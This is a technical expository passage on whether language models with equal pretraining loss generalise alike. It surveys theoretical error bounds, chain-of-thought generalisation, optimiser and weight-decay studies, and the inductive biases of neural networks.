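Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning. They build on a theoretical setting from Xie and colleagues (2022), in which a random process generates each document's text according to a hidden concept, such as people's nationalities. A prompt lists several examples, such as "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", with a separator between them, and ends with a name whose nationality the model must supply. Xie and colleagues had proved that a model that matches the training distribution perfectly will give the right answer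 once the prompt contains enough examples.

Reizinger and colleagues take this perfect model and change its predictions only for prompts that contain a particular number of examples. For these prompts, they make the two most likely answers almost equally probable, with the wrong one slightly ahead. A program that picks the most likely answer then gets all these prompts wrong. Suppose one document in a million has this form, and the right answer originally had a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. The change adds 0.53 bits to the expected loss on such a document, but only 0.0000005 bits to the average over all documents.

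Prompts of this form become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows, because every separator has to appear in exactly the right place. So for any permitted excess loss, however small, there is a prompt length beyond which some model within that limit fails. Reizinger and colleagues call a property ε-non-identifiable if a model can lack it and still have an excess loss of at most ε.

The theorem proves that such models exist, not that training finds them. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even fairly small transformers, whose loss is only near the optimum, learn in context, which they again attribute to inductive bias. The training data may also contribute. The web has many glossaries, tables and exercise sheets, so short lists of examples are not especially rare, and a model that handled them badly would have a noticeably higher loss. The theorem matters more for unusual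 formats and very long prompts.

A model's current outputs, even on every possible input, don't determine how it will behave after further training. Reizinger and colleagues note that different parameters can produce the same outputs but respond differently to fine-tuning. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by the product of two parameters. Parameters of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as 10 and 0.1, but if the optimiser takes a small step in response to the same error, the product changes about 50 times as much in the second case.

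### How much a small excess loss can hide

Li and Teng calculate how far a low loss limits a model's errors on each kind of text. They compare a real model ρ with the ideal predictor ξ, the Bayesian mixture of the training sources, each weighted by its share *w*. The model's excess loss of η bits is a total for the whole sequence, not an average per token. *S*(μ, ρ) is the model's total squared error on text from source μ, the same measure as in Solomonoff's guarantee.

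If the test texts come from the sources in the same proportions as the training data, the model's error exceeds the ideal predictor's by very little on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\bigl[S(\mu,\rho)-S(\mu,\xi)\bigr]\;\le\;\eta\,\ln 2.$$

The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance of a set of values from any point equals their mean squared distance from their average, plus the squared distance between that point and the average. In the game with coins A and B, the ideal forecast after one head is 0.68, because A has a posterior probability of 0.8. Its expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.0576. A forecast of 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.0580, and the difference of 0.0004 is exactly 0.02². Both forecasts have the same error from not knowing the source. Any further error comes only from a model's distance from the ideal forecast, which the excess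 loss limits.

For a single source, the guarantee is much weaker:

$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The factor in front is about 1.1. The first term in the brackets also applies to the ideal predictor, which needs some evidence before it can recognise the source. The second term arises because a model's excess loss may be spread unevenly. If all the excess falls on a source that supplies one document in a million, the excess on those documents is a million times the average.

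To prove that errors this large can occur, Li and Teng damage a good predictor in a way that barely raises its training loss. Suppose a source always produces the same sequence of zeros and ones, and an opening of that sequence has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, under the whole training mixture. The damaged predictor matches the ideal one except along this sequence after this opening, where its next *N* forecasts are 50–50 guesses. Each guess adds at most 1 bit of loss when a document reaches it, and at most one document in a million does, so the total excess loss is at most *N* × 2⁻²⁰ bits.

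With an allowance of η = 0.001 bits, this permits 1,048 ruined forecasts. On text from the chosen source, each one gives two symbols a probability of 0.5 when one of them was certain. Its squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the total is 524. If the source's share is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error on it would be at most about 14, however long the sequence. Averaged over all the sources, however, the ruined forecasts add at most 0.0005 to the squared error, so a test on typical data would not reveal them.

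Li and Teng prove that, for Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, errors of this order are possible on infinitely many sources. The possible error doubles with each additional bit in the source's shortest program, while the total error of Solomonoff induction itself grows at most in proportion to the program's length. A model that only comes close to Solomonoff induction in loss can lose this guarantee for complicated sources.

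These limits become very loose at realistic losses. Nobody knows the excess loss of a real language model, but suppose it were 0.01 bits per token, or 10 bits over a 1,000-token document. The average guarantee would still be useful, because it would limit the additional squared error to 6.9 over the whole document, or about 0.007 per prediction. For a source that supplies one document in a thousand, the single-source limit would be about 11,000. That limit would be uninformative, because the squared error on one prediction can never exceed 2, so the total for the document can never exceed 2,000.

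### When the mix of tasks changes

People who use a language model do not ask for documents in the proportions in which the web contains them. Li and Teng therefore also consider a new mix in which every source has at most *C* times its old share. They compare the model with ξ′, the ideal predictor for the new mix:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w'}\bigl[S(\mu,\rho)-S(\mu,\xi')\bigr]\;\le\;\ln 2\,\Bigl(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\Bigr)^2.$$

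If the mix stays the same, *C* is 1 and the formula reduces to the average guarantee. If the new mix is a single source, *C* is 1/*w* and the limit is of the same order as the single-source limit. The table gives values for the cases in between. Even a perfect model of the old mix would have part of the additional error, because it would start each document with the wrong probabilities for its source.

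| Largest increase in any source's share (*C*) | Limit for a perfect model of the old mix | Limit with η = 0.001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 903 |

This result supports the commenter's claim that low loss across many situations is some reason to expect low loss in others, but that reason weakens as the mix of situations changes more. If the model's excess loss is 0.001 bits, a hundredfold change in the mix adds little error beyond what a perfect model would have, while after a millionfold change the model's imperfection accounts for nearly all of the possible error.

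The limit on a model's average error over a group of related tasks depends on their combined share of the training data, so averaging a rare task with many similar ones gives a tighter limit. Developers can also tighten the limit by raising the group's share. If the share rises from a millionth to 1%, and the model reaches the same excess loss on the new mixture, the limit falls from 903 to 5.8. A similar calculation supports replay, the practice of including some of the original pretraining data during fine-tuning, because both the old and the new tasks then keep a substantial share.

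Li and Teng suggest that it could also help to train on a higher power of each sequence's total loss, which penalises large losses on rare sequences more heavily. If the loss is squared, the damaging term for a single source grows with the square root of η/*w* instead of η/*w*, where η is now the excess on the new objective. They give a proof but have not trained a model this way.

### New problems made of familiar steps

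A problem can be new as a whole even if every step in its solution is familiar. Few people have seen the sum 48,317 + 9,268 + 70,455, but anyone who can add digits and carry can work it out. A model that writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought reasoning) might likewise solve problems unlike any in its training data. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) prove a limit on the errors of such a model in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*.

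In their setting, a problem takes *T* steps. At each step, the model reads the current state of the work and writes *k* tokens, which become part of the next state. Training covers each kind of step separately but includes no complete solution and no pair of a problem with its final answer. Let *Rᵢ* be the model's average loss per token on step *i*, in nats, measured on states from correct solutions. Let *B* be the largest loss possible on one token, which is finite because the researchers cap it. Then

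$$\text{loss on the final answer}\;\le\;\frac{B\,k}{\ln 2}\,\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i.$$

Until its first mistake, the model sees only states that a correct solution would contain, so it is still on familiar inputs and its training loss is informative. The model always writes the token it considers most likely. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on it was at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A low average loss therefore means that mistakes are rare. The chance of any mistake in the whole solution is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step.

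With ten steps of five tokens each and an average loss of 0.001 nats per token, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 10 × 5 × 0.001 / 0.69, or about 7%. With 100 steps, the bound rises to 72%. Liang and colleagues show that, in general, the bound must grow in proportion to the number of steps, because in some tasks every mistake carries through to the answer. Errors from having too few training examples grow more slowly, with the square root of the number of steps, because examples from all the steps train the same model.

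They tested the idea with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with about 4 billion parameters. The task was to apply a list of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a short sequence of symbols. Some models learned to write out every intermediate result, while others gave only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Training data | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
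|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Single operations | no | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Chains of three | yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Chains of three | no | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Writing out the steps helped greatly, as it did with Abreu and colleagues' two-step factual questions. It also helped with new combinations. In one test, the training data included reversal on its own but never as part of a chain. With written steps, the model solved 87% of the nine-step problems, compared with 6% without them.

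Accuracy nevertheless fell faster than it would have if each step had the same independent chance of failing. In that case, the model trained on chains of three, which was 99.3% accurate over three steps, would have been about 98% accurate over nine, but it was only 79% accurate. This is probably because the early states of a long problem contained more remaining operations than any state in the training data, so they were unfamiliar too. Accuracy fell most steeply for the model trained on single operations, which is the closest to the theorem's setting.

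The theorem assumes that training covered the states that arise in correct solutions. Liang and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption, but it adds a penalty for each step. The penalty is the largest difference that any model of the given type could have between its loss on the training states and its loss on the new states. For a flexible type of model, this can be almost as large as the maximum loss. Reizinger and colleagues' transformers illustrate why, since models of the same type had nearly the same loss on legal strings but behaved in opposite ways on illegal ones. The extended version therefore guarantees little when the steps themselves are new.

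Each state must also contain everything the model needs for the next step. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. The problems in these experiments specified which operation to apply next, whereas someone trying to prove a new theorem may know every rule of inference the proof will use but not the order in which to use them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about carrying out long calculations than about discovering a solution. It also covers only supervised training on steps, so it does not apply directly to models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

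### Applying the results to real text

Prompts with a probability of exactly zero do arise in practice, when a prompt is longer than any text used in training. The loss then does not constrain the forecasts beyond the training length. This can be a serious problem, as when Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed on Markov sequences longer than those used in training. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem.

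A finite training set creates further gaps. If every toss of a fair coin in a small sample comes up tails, a model that fits the sample best may give heads a probability of zero, which makes its population loss infinite. Li and Teng prove that the contribution of such samples to the average squared error shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate depends on the probability of the rarest possible sequence, which for whole documents is so small that the proof would require an impossibly large dataset. In practice, developers rely on the loss on held-out text, which hardly measures rare sources because few documents from those sources appear in the held-out sample either.

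It is also unclear what counts as a source in real text. Suppose a user asks in Welsh for advice about tenancy law. If Welsh legal advice is a separate source, its share of the web is tiny, and a low average loss guarantees almost nothing about the answer. But Welsh text and English legal advice are each much more common. A model that has learned the language and the law separately could combine them, and the forecasting rule would predict a competent answer. A model that has learned legal advice only as a pattern of English phrases could have nearly the same loss but answer badly. Which of the two models results depends on the inductive bias of training.

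## Do trained models with equal loss behave alike?

Proofs show that models with equal loss can behave differently. To find out how much trained models differ in practice, researchers train several to about the same loss and compare them on other tests. Some studies found clear differences, while others found that models trained on the same data end up much alike.

### Text with a known minimum loss

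With real text, it is hard to tell whether two models with similar losses are both near the minimum. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating their own text from three sources: a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree of hidden symbols, a random process that moves through hidden states and emits a token from each, and a small language model called OPT, restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They could calculate each source's true probabilities and therefore the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats per token for the grammar.

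Their models learned to fill in a missing token from the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token from the text before it. Both tasks use the same loss formula.

The task in each test was to predict information that the text did not state, such as which of the grammar's 50 hidden symbols appeared at a given point in the tree. Liu and colleagues mostly used a linear probe, which means they froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from weighted sums of the model's internal activations. A high score means the activations already contain the answer in an accessible form.

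Three changes affected the scores but hardly changed the loss. Longer training raised the scores even after the loss had levelled off. Larger models scored 6.9 percentage points higher on the grammar's text, 4.5 points higher on the hidden-state text and 2.0 points higher on OPT's text. The third change was meant to lower the scores. While the model was learning to predict text, the researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on its activations, then adjusted the model to make that classifier fail on new examples.

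| Model of the grammar's text | Loss (nats) | Accuracy, symbol spanning 32 tokens | Accuracy, symbol spanning 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

For the lookup table, Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the true probabilities instead of a network's activations. A large enough network could store these probabilities and so reach the lowest possible loss, but the classifier scored worst with them. An ordinary model's activations therefore contain useful information about a sentence that is hard to recover from even perfect predictions.

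The effect of size is better evidence about ordinary training than the sabotage, which shows only that someone can produce a worse model with the same loss. A large network can imitate a small one exactly, for example by repeating its parameters, and would then have the same loss and probe score. Training could have produced such a copy, but it produced a network with a higher probe score instead.

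These models still made almost the same predictions, because a model at the minimum loss must give the true probabilities. They differed in their internal workings, which matter when someone trains a probe or fine-tunes the model.

### Flat minima

Liu and colleagues found that the models with better scores were at flatter minima. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, while at a sharp one the same changes raise it a lot. They measured sharpness by adding up how steeply the loss curves upwards along each parameter θᵢ:

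$$\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla^2 L) = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}.$$

Adding small random noise with variance ε² to every parameter raises the loss by about ε²/2 times this sum on average.

The sum was 19.3 for the sabotaged model and 8.0 for the ordinary one. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, the sum fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To make that comparison fair, the researchers treated each small model as a large one with repeated parameters.

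Liu and colleagues also worked out a simple case by hand. Each sentence is a row of equally many left and right brackets, and the model has to fill in a missing one. A network can do this with two units that count the brackets, or with many random units whose contributions largely cancel. Both networks predict perfectly, but the counting network is flatter. The test task is to count the excess of one kind of bracket in arbitrary rows. They proved that the flattest solution, given *n* examples of this task, learns it perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 99.9% for ten examples.

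Flatness does not always predict how well a model will do on downstream tasks. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models of up to 204 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested them on 36 chemical properties. The same measure of sharpness failed to predict which versions of a model would do well. Longer training also had the opposite effect from the one Liu and colleagues saw, as probe scores on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to get worse while the loss fell. These comparisons were not made at equal loss, but they count against using flatness as a general substitute for loss.

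### A minimum close to every source's own

A real training corpus is much more varied than text from a known generator, since it combines web pages, mathematics, code and much else. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that training minimises the average loss over all these sources. The parameters that do this may be far from the best parameters for any one source.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and trains on two sources. Each source's loss is its lowest value plus the squared distance from its own best setting. Training could end halfway between the two best settings in either of two regions:

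| | Sources far apart | Sources close together |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to each source's best setting | 1 | 0.2 |
| Each source's lowest loss | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Training loss at the halfway point | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Loss on a new task whose best setting is twice as far away | 5.00 | 2.12 |

The training loss is the same in both regions, but the model does much better on the new task where the sources lie close together. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for losses of this shape. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the *K* training sources, then on average

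$$\text{loss on the new task} = \text{training loss} + \frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K},$$

where *a* measures how steeply the losses curve and σ² how widely the best settings are spread. The penalty shrinks as the number of sources grows. Chen and colleagues note that real corpora often have more than 50, so the formula predicts a small advantage unless the best settings lie far apart.

Finding the best parameters for every source during training would take far too much computation, so Nexus uses gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and an optimiser moves the other way. Standard training computes the gradients for several batches of text at the same point, adds them up and takes one step. With Nexus, a temporary copy of the model takes a small step after each batch, so each new gradient is computed at the point the copy has reached. Nexus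 then passes the copy's total movement to an ordinary optimiser, as if it were a gradient, and makes a fresh copy.

Training on the batches in turn lowers the loss and, to a good approximation, also favours parameter values where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. At those values, a step that improves predictions for one source also improves them for others. The procedure added 2.5% to the training time of the largest model.

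### How large the gain from Nexus is

Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the next token. At the largest size, the loss was 1.606 with AdamW, the most widely used optimiser for language models, and 1.602 with Nexus added. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, was 44% with AdamW alone and 59% with Nexus added. The 15% improvement reported in the paper's summary is this gain of 15 percentage points, which amounts to about a third more correct answers.

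This is the most favourable result. For several versions of the 3-billion-parameter experiment, the table gives the figure for AdamW, then the figure with Nexus. The last column is the drop in average loss on the text of eight benchmarks.

| Version | Pretraining loss | GSM8K | Average of eight benchmarks | Drop in benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.606, 1.602 | 44%, 59% | 37.1%, 40.3% | 0.03 |
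| Twice as much training text | 1.591, 1.588 | 54%, 62% | 38.0%, 41.7% | 0.03 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | 1.526, 1.528 | 60%, 59% | 41.0%, 43.4% | 0.03 |
| Public dataset | 1.330, 1.338 | 44%, 47% | 39.0%, 41.2% | 0.03 |
| 70% mathematics instead of 10% | 1.033, 1.040 | 77%, 76% | 41.7%, 44.1% | 0.01 |

With a different learning-rate decay schedule, AdamW alone scored 60% on GSM8K. The large gain on that benchmark is therefore sensitive to the schedule, and it accounts for more than half of the average gain in the main experiment. The average gain still looks real, because it appears in every row and a second run of the main experiment gave nearly the same averages. The drop in benchmark loss is also several times larger than any drop in pretraining loss.

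Nexus helped most with whichever subject was scarce in the training data. When the share of mathematics rose from 10% to 70%, the gain on GSM8K disappeared, while the gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that Nexus works like an automatic adjustment of the data mixture. That would fit Li and Teng's analysis, in which two models with the same average loss distribute their errors differently over common and rare sources.

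The evidence for the geometric explanation is weaker. Nexus reduced the distance from the trained parameters to the pretraining sources' own minima by less than 1%. On GSM8K, where accuracy rose most, the measured similarity between the training gradient and the benchmark's gradient fell. Nexus also led to much flatter minima. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the steepest curvature after 50,000 training steps was 1.6 with Nexus and 8.3 with AdamW. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate the effect of closeness from that of flatness.

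### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Weight decay, a common training setting, can have a similar effect to Nexus, which is a purpose-built method. It shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, and developers usually set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned each one on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. They call a model's ability to learn from such further training its plasticity.

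Some models with similar pretraining losses differed after fine-tuning, and some with a higher loss ended up better. The clearest case is a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter with three strengths of weight decay. Its loss was 2.609 at the usual strength, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the model with the lowest loss.

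In four of the five groups of models, the strength that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the 4-billion-parameter group, the two were the same. Lower loss still tended to go with better results, but Han and colleagues call these correlations only suggestive because no group had more than ten models.

They also trained linear probes to detect the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review. The probes were generally more accurate on models with stronger weight decay, which suggests that more information was accessible to fine-tuning in those models. This resembles the result of Liu and colleagues, except that the text is real and the losses are not at their minimum.

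Fine-tuning can also change which of two models looks better. Before Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one pair of their models on example answers, the AdamW model had the higher average accuracy, at 41.4% against 39.9% for the Nexus model. Afterwards, the Nexus model led by 42.7% to 40.7%, as one might have expected from its lower loss on the benchmark text.

### Evidence that the data matter most

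The strongest contrary evidence comes from comparing losses on different kinds of text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plots loss on general text against loss on tasks such as science questions for more than 6,000 versions of models saved at various stages of training. The task loss measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, not whether it would choose that answer.

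As a model trains, its points trace out a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx k\,\bigl(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}}\bigr)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}},$$

where the two *E*s are the lowest losses a model trained on that data could reach, and *k* and κ are constants fitted to the points. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Model size, context length and the tested optimiser settings left the curve almost unchanged, and the choice of tokenizer made only a minor difference. Changing the training data moved it substantially.

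Even a very different architecture had little effect. Llama is a transformer, which can access every earlier token in its context, while Mamba compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
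| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (a mixed collection) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. When the training data is the same, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do worse on the tasks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. We therefore can't infer much about a model's abilities from its loss unless we also know what it was trained on.

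Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, but they mention exceptions. In one, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) grew a model during training by adding layers initialised from those of a smaller version, which markedly changed how loss translated into accuracy. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which narrow, deep transformers did better than wide, shallow ones with the same loss. They add that ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly, handled unfamiliar problems better than the otherwise similar BERT on an artificial reasoning task. Architectures that differ in depth or in the reuse of layers may therefore depart from the common curve that Llama and Mamba follow.

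### Six optimisers and one pattern of losses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, looked more closely at how losses vary from text to text. Suppose one model has a lower average loss than another. It might be slightly better everywhere, or much better on some texts and worse on others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap is the same everywhere, so that for two models with parameters θ and θ′ and any token *d*,

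$$L(\theta, d) - L(\theta', d) = C.$$

One study trained models with 124 million parameters using six optimisers, including Adam and the newer Muon. All the models started with the same parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. After 10,000 steps, the study compared the Adam and Muon models on 20,480 batches of new text. Their losses differed by about 0.07 on nearly every batch.

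The researchers measured this with an agreement score that equals 1 when two models' losses differ only by a constant. The score between Adam and each of the other optimisers exceeded 0.95 after 2,000 steps. It also exceeded 0.95 with different random starting points, different attention mechanisms and a network half as wide, but not with a network one twelfth as wide. The researchers report the same conclusions for models of up to 4.5 billion parameters.

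This regularity also explains why loss curves from different optimisers show the same small bumps. Switching batches of text changes the loss about 50 times as much as a single training step does, so the bumps mainly reflect which batches are hard.

The pattern did not hold when the training data differed. When one model trained on general web text and the other on scientific papers or computer code, the agreement score never reached 0.95, even if both used Adam. When the models trained on two different collections of general web text, the score rose and then fell. Zhang et al. and Mayilvahanan et al. agree that the data determine which texts a model predicts well, while most other choices determine how far training has progressed.

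### What each study could detect

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different things, such as models' outputs and their internal workings. Liu and colleagues' models had almost the same output probabilities, so they would probably have passed the test for a constant gap, yet their probe scores differed. The parameters and activations of Zhang and colleagues' models became less alike during training, while their losses continued to change together. However, Zhang and colleagues' measure compares activations unit by unit, so it would also register a difference if two models stored the same information in different units. Models with similar losses across texts could therefore still produce different results after fine-tuning.

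The tests for similarity were also too coarse to rule out an effect as small as that of Nexus. If ℓ and ℓ′ are two models' losses on each batch, the agreement score is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell - \ell')}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell) + \mathrm{Var}(\ell')}.$$

Suppose each model's loss varies across batches with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats because some batches are harder than others. A score of 0.95 then allows the gap between the models' losses to vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats, which is about as large as the drop in benchmark loss that Nexus achieved. Averaging over a batch also hides differences between individual tokens that cancel out. In the comparison of Llama and Mamba, the 0.16 difference in task loss on FineWeb-Edu is five times the drop from Nexus, though it looks small next to the effect of the data.

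Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the loss on GSM8K's text fell from 1.259 to 1.227 while accuracy rose by 15 points. On the public dataset, that loss rose slightly with Nexus, but accuracy still improved by three points. Measuring only loss can miss such changes. Conversely, one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never did better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers fell steadily along the curve.

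The studies also varied different parts of training, so a finding that optimiser settings hardly matter applies only to the settings researchers tried and the stage at which they tested the model. Chen and colleagues' own results support the view that ordinary optimisers have much the same bias. Their curves of benchmark loss against pretraining loss almost coincided for AdamW and Muon, and only Nexus was clearly better at the same pretraining loss. Smaller batches had a similar but weaker effect, and they also slowed training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried weight decay strengths of 0.033 and 0.1, while the benefits that Han and colleagues found began above 0.1 and appeared after fine-tuning.

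The effect of model size depends on how close the models are to the minimum loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a larger model could hardly reduce the loss further, so its advantage appeared only in the probes. On real text, a larger model usually reaches a lower loss and moves further along the same curve, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. The benefit of Nexus grew with model size, from 0.8 points of average accuracy at 130 million parameters to 3.2 points in the largest model. Such an effect would be harder to see in most of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves, which had about 420 million parameters or fewer.

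For developers choosing between ordinary training methods on the same data, pretraining loss is a good guide to how a base model will predict similar text. It is a weaker guide to accuracy on a particular task or to results after fine-tuning, and a poor guide when the training data differ.

Equal loss also predicts similar behaviour less reliably on unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on web pages and tested them on scientific papers and code. Models trained with different optimisers agreed less on this text, though their agreement generally improved with training. They showed no clear agreement on random strings of tokens. In Reizinger and colleagues' toy language, changing only the random starting point changed how often a model followed the rule after illegal prompts.

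## Where do inductive biases come from, and what do they favour?

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the model's architecture, its optimiser and the data all affect which one it learns. In a given architecture, many parameter settings produce some rules and very few produce others. The optimiser follows a particular path through those settings. The model may also extend a pattern from one part of the data to another, and the order of the examples can affect where training ends.

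### How many parameter settings produce each rule

A very small network shows how an architecture can favour simple rules. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each unit multiplies its two inputs by weights, adds the products and a bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If every weight and bias can be −1, 0 or 1, the nine parameters have 3⁹ = 19,683 possible settings. Only 16 rules turn two such inputs into one output, and some are produced by far more settings than others. The table shows five of these rules.

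| Rule | Parameter settings |
|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 11,458 |
| Always output 1 | 5,100 |
| Copy the first input | 273 |
| Output 1 if at least one input is 1 (OR) | 281 |
| Output 1 if the inputs differ (XOR) | 10 |

Suppose the network has to fit three examples: the output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Only OR and XOR fit, and they differ only in the missing case, where both inputs are 1. Of the 291 settings that fit, 281 produce OR, so choosing one of the 291 at random gives OR 97% of the time, even without an optimiser.

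Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this simplicity bias in networks with seven inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules, far too many to list. The researchers instead drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network and recorded the rule that each one produced. To measure a rule's complexity *K*(*f*), they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and estimated how far the row could be compressed. The probability of drawing a particular rule had an upper limit that fell exponentially with its complexity:

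$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. Complex rules are also exponentially more numerous than simple ones. In this network the two effects roughly cancelled, so a random setting was about as likely to produce a rule of low complexity as one of high complexity. Someone who picked a rule at random, instead of a parameter setting, would almost always get a complex one.

To test whether this bias helps networks generalise, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks with the original and weakened biases on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target rule was simple, the network with the weaker bias did much worse. Rules picked at random from those that fit the training examples did no better than chance. Both networks did poorly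 on very complex targets, so the bias helps only when the data have a simple structure.

The weakened network still gave the simplest rules a probability about 10²⁵ times the average, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex rules. It usually learned a rule more complex than the target, while the ordinary network usually learned one simpler than the target.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that extra parameters need not make complex rules more likely. A large network can contain a small one that does all the useful computation, while many of the remaining parameters can vary without much effect on the output. So if a small network fits the data, an enormous number of settings of the large network fit it in nearly the same way.

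Their theorem covers networks with a common type of unit, the ReLU, and weights within a fixed range. Suppose a network of width *w* and depth *d* closely reproduces the true rule. Someone then draws a network of width *W* and depth *D* at random from all those that fit *n* examples. With high probability, its error rate on new inputs is at most roughly

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million parameters. The limit still rises with the size of the large network, so it explains why extra parameters do little harm, but not why they often help.

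### Does gradient descent add anything?

If most networks that fit the data also generalise, gradient descent may just be a fast way to find one of them. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard dataset. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting points and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images.

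There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 test images as odd or even, and a network that fits the training images could in principle produce any of them. Only about one labelling in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared SGD-trained networks with a mathematical approximation of random networks that fit the training data. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximation. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results of both methods. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the inductive bias, though changing its settings produced smaller differences.

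The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used finite networks and a much cruder method called Guess & Check, which draws every parameter at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until a network classifies all the training images correctly. According to the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes and a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks did about as well as those trained by SGD.

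Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this, which says that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume in parameter space than those that don't. This is close to the view of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the two proposals make similar predictions.

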